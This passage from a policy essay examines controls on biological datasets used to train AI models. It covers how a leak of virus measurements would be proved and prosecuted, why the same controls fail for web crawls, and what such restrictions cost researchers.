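In June, an engineer at an AI developer in a third country sends the custodian 2,000 rows from a file that a manager has bought. The record numbers are gone. The developer says it made the measurements itself, which is possible in principle. But every laboratory measurement includes a small random error. If an independent repeat gives the same last digit one time in ten, about 200 of the 2,000 rows should match the custodian's data exactly. All 2,000 do, so someone must have copied them. If the thief had altered the numbers slightly, this test would be less conclusive and any planted markers would matter more.

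To convict the person who exported the file, a prosecutor would need to prove several things:

- The data was controlled. The list entry and the dated record in the register show this.
- The rows are a copy. The matching errors show this.
- The defendant took them. The log identifies an account and a key, but a person is harder to identify. A copy on the defendant's computer would be much stronger evidence.
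- The data went abroad without a licence. Emails, cloud storage records or a payment could show this, though some of them may be in another country.
- The defendant knew it was forbidden. The signed terms, the training record and the false label on the file all help.

The case could easily fail on the third point, because the defendant can say that a colleague borrowed the key. UK Biobank has found that even distinctive record numbers can point to two different projects. A screenshot in one of the Xianyu listings contained numbers issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that this hospital obtained from the seller had been issued to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. By June, nobody had clearly explained the discrepancy. Britain's data regulator is looking into whether a third party committed a crime, but British courts would have trouble reaching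 a suspect in China.

A case against the developer would need evidence that it trained on the file. Tests of the finished model could seldom prove this. Investigators would do better to look for the file on the developer's servers and for the payment in its accounts, for which they would need help from the country where it is based.

### The same steps for a web crawl

Now suppose the government applies the same procedure to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from public web pages.

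| Step | Measurements of the virus protein | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | One laboratory decides to make it | Anyone with a crawler can make one without telling the government |
| Description | The virus, the type of measurement and the number of variants | No test separates it from other collections of web pages |
| Licence | An identifiable exporter applies | The text is already public, so it is usually exempt |
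| Access | A custodian checks each user | Users can download an older corpus or crawl the web themselves |
| Logging | One system records every use | Each website sees only visits to its own pages |
| Suspected leak | Matching errors reveal a copy | Matching text proves nothing, because the same pages are in many collections |
| Evidence of guilt | Logs, payments and signed terms | The defendant can say, perhaps truthfully, that it collected the pages itself |

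A government could still try to keep a particular corpus in a secure environment. But training a large model there would take about 20,000 chips, so the environment would have to be one of the world's larger data centres. Few developers would pay for that when they could get similar text for free.

*The Conscience Fallacy* suggests instead policing large-scale training through the computing power it uses. A government could then tell that a developer is training a large model, but not which web pages the developer is using, and it would miss fine-tuning on the virus measurements.

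### What these controls cost science

Even a control that works can do a lot of damage. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it had to notify 28,582 researchers, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Calculations stopped halfway, and some researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines and delays to paid projects. Almost seven months later, the platform had still not reopened. Restrictions also conflict with normal scientific practice, since most journals and many funders expect authors to share their data.

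Access controls burden some researchers more than others. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. A well-known university has a recognisable email address, a legal department and a biosafety officer, while a start-up in Nairobi may have none of these. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Some scientists may also be reluctant to give their names because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. But a secure environment with free computing could help small laboratories that could not afford to analyse the data themselves.

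Officials are also likely to restrict too much. A committee that releases a dangerous dataset will be blamed if someone misuses it, but hardly anyone will notice if it restricts a harmless one. Even a fairly accurate committee would make many such mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 datasets are dangerous. If the committee restricts all of those and 5% of the rest, 495 of the 595 restricted datasets, or about five in six, will be harmless. Appeals would help, as would an expiry date on every restriction, which would make officials justify renewing it.

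Finally, others can repeat a measurement. If the virus experiments took two years, a competent foreign laboratory could probably repeat them in about the same time, or less with better robots. Knowing that the experiments had worked would also make them easier to repeat. Secrecy would delay an amateur for much longer, because an amateur has no such laboratory.

BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* accepts that such controls would only buy time, but says that nobody is testing whether they would work or building the institutions to run them. The criticism about testing is out of date, because Maiwald and colleagues have now measured what a model loses when it is trained without viral proteins, though not what it loses without functional measurements. The criticism about institutions is still largely fair. The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it, such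 as developing vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders. The government should lift the restriction on a dataset once another laboratory publishes equivalent measurements, because the restriction then only inconveniences people who obey the rules.
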